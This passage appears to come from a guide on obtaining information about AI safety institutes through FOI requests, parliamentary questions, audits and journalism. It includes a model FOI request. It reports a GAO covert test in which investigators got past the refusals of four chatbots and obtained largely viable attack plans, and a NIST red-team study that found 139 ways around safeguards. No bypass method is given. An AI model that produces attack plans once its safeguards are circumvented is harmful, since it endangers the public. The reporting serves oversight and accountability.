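|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
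| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages, mostly emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

ONCD wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the August statement that the framework was unclassified, because Exemption 1 covers only classified information. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the document later.

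The other grounds vary in strength. For Exemption 3, ONCD cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The Act less clearly covers rules the government wrote and showed to companies. Exemption 5 fits the draft order well, which reportedly includes a discussion with government lawyers. But the privilege for internal deliberation generally ends once officials have made their decision, and the White House had called the framework final. ONCD also claimed the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents, though showing the framework to companies may have weakened that claim.

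The government's case for withholding the trusted partners' names is stronger. ONCD said it had derived the names from confidential customer lists, the kind of information Exemption 4 is meant to protect. Even so, a judge might ask why ONCD could not release the emails with the names removed.

Protect Democracy received no documents, but the index shows that, at least five weeks before finishing the framework, the government began telling companies which trusted partners had clearance. The only legal basis it cited was a draft order written nine days before the president signed the final version. No document in the index is described as terms for GOLD EAGLE. Requesters can now ask for the framework by its exact title and date.

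Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. On 3 December the White House published some deadlines for a separate voluntary accord with AI companies, including 31 December for hiring external auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those deadlines do not show what is in the withheld framework.

### Questions from legislators

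A British MP can put a written question to a minister without worrying about exemptions or costs. But the minister can refuse to answer without citing a legal ground, and the MP can't appeal to the Information Commissioner. In reply to such questions, ministers have said that the Taskforce had 14 researchers early on, and that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests. Written questions seem to work best for staffing and other administrative facts.

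A select committee can keep asking for information and can invite officials to give evidence in public. When the Business and Trade Committee complained to UK AISI's director, he replied with a letter confirming that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1.

Members of the US Congress asked why CAISI had stopped publishing but had received no public explanation by November. A member who gets no answer can still ask an auditor to investigate.

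### What auditors can add

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and investigations for Congress, released a report on whether AI chatbots could help someone plan an attack. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested it, according to MeriTalk (2026). In spring 2026 GAO investigators had covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid.

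Each platform resisted in some way, for example by refusing requests or suspending an account. The investigators got past these protections and obtained usable information from all four in less than 12 hours of testing each. They checked the resulting plans through research, site visits and consultations with experts, and judged them "largely viable". The plans contained errors, including inaccurate maps and a date with no event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

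GAO named the four platforms but did not reveal which one produced which result. It also withheld the prompts and the methods of getting past the safeguards, because others could have copied them. Leaving the names off the detailed results matters less to readers here than in UK AISI's Trends Report. All four platforms failed GAO's test, so customers of any of them know that the product they use failed.

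GAO printed the developers' written replies in its report, and they are almost as useful as its findings. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured how much the chatbots added to what people could find without them. GAO said that such a comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. It also agreed that it had run too few tests for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. OpenAI complained that GAO had not always separated ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. Institutes could also print developers' objections.

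OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and judged that three, less than 1 percent, fell short of its policies. Despite this low rate, the investigators had obtained information they could use in an attack. OpenAI also said that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts behind those three responses, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO did not independently check that claim.

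Auditors make a good second source because they depend less on developers' goodwill. GAO used ordinary accounts and did not tell the companies about its tests, so it had no early access to lose by publishing bad results. But it could test only models that were already on sale, and the public did not see the findings for about half a year. GAO also withheld its methods, which may have slowed fixes. In Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asks GAO for any further detail it can share so that the company can reproduce the results.

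Auditors also have limited power over private companies. For an October 2024 review, developers gave GAO only high-level information about their training data.

GAO's November report covers commercial products and doesn't examine CAISI's work. An audit of CAISI itself could reveal more about its reporting, because GAO has a legal right to most federal agencies' records. GAO could find out what "more than 40" evaluations means, how many have a written report, and who ordered the halt in publication. In Britain, the National Audit Office can examine whether departments spend public money well, and could ask UK AISI similar questions about its £66 million budget.

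### What journalists can add

Reporters can get information from people who would never answer a formal request. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises WIRED's account of an unpublished study from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems and found 139 new ways to get around their safeguards. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. But a former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, so the problem began before the 2026 halt.

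Readers usually can't check unnamed sources, but a news story can help someone write a precise request. Protect Democracy, for example, cited an Axios story as evidence that the framework existed and was complete. Journalists also notice when published pages disappear. After Reuters found that the government's notice of its testing agreements had disappeared, the old link began redirecting to CAISI's website. Readers who rely on a page like that can save a copy.

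### Drafting a request

These steps improve the chances of getting an answer:

1. Find out which body holds the records, and check what it has already published.
2. Ask for counts, dates, policies and definitions. A request to NIST could ask how CAISI defined an "evaluation" when it counted more than 40, and for the completion date of each one.
3. Give a period and, where possible, a document's title. Avoid phrases such as "all correspondence", which can push a British request over the cost limit. Splitting it up may not help, because an authority can add together the costs of similar requests within 60 working days.
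4. Leave out model names, prompts and results by topic. If a model's name is essential, wait until the model is on sale.
5. Number the items and ask the authority to consider each one separately. Ask it to release whatever it can and to identify the exemption it is applying to the rest. In the United States, also request an index of the withheld records.
6. Note the deadline and appeal if necessary. In Britain, the usual order is an internal review, the Information Commissioner and then the tribunal. In the United States, it is an appeal to the agency and then a lawsuit.

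A British request could read:

> Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, please send me the following information about the AI Security Institute for the year to 31 March 2026: (1) the number of different AI models it tested, and how many of these it tested before release; (2) the number of full-time equivalent staff in post on the last day of the year, with technical staff shown separately; (3) the number of recommendations it made to developers, and how many it has recorded as accepted, rejected or still open; and (4) its current written policy on when to publish test results, with the date of approval. I am not asking for the names of models or developers, or for any test results. Please consider each item separately. If you withhold anything, please tell me which exemption applies and release the rest.

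The third item is the most likely to fail, because the institute may not keep such a record and the Act does not require it to create new information. If the department replies that it holds no such figures, the requester at least learns that the institute doesn't track whether developers follow its advice.
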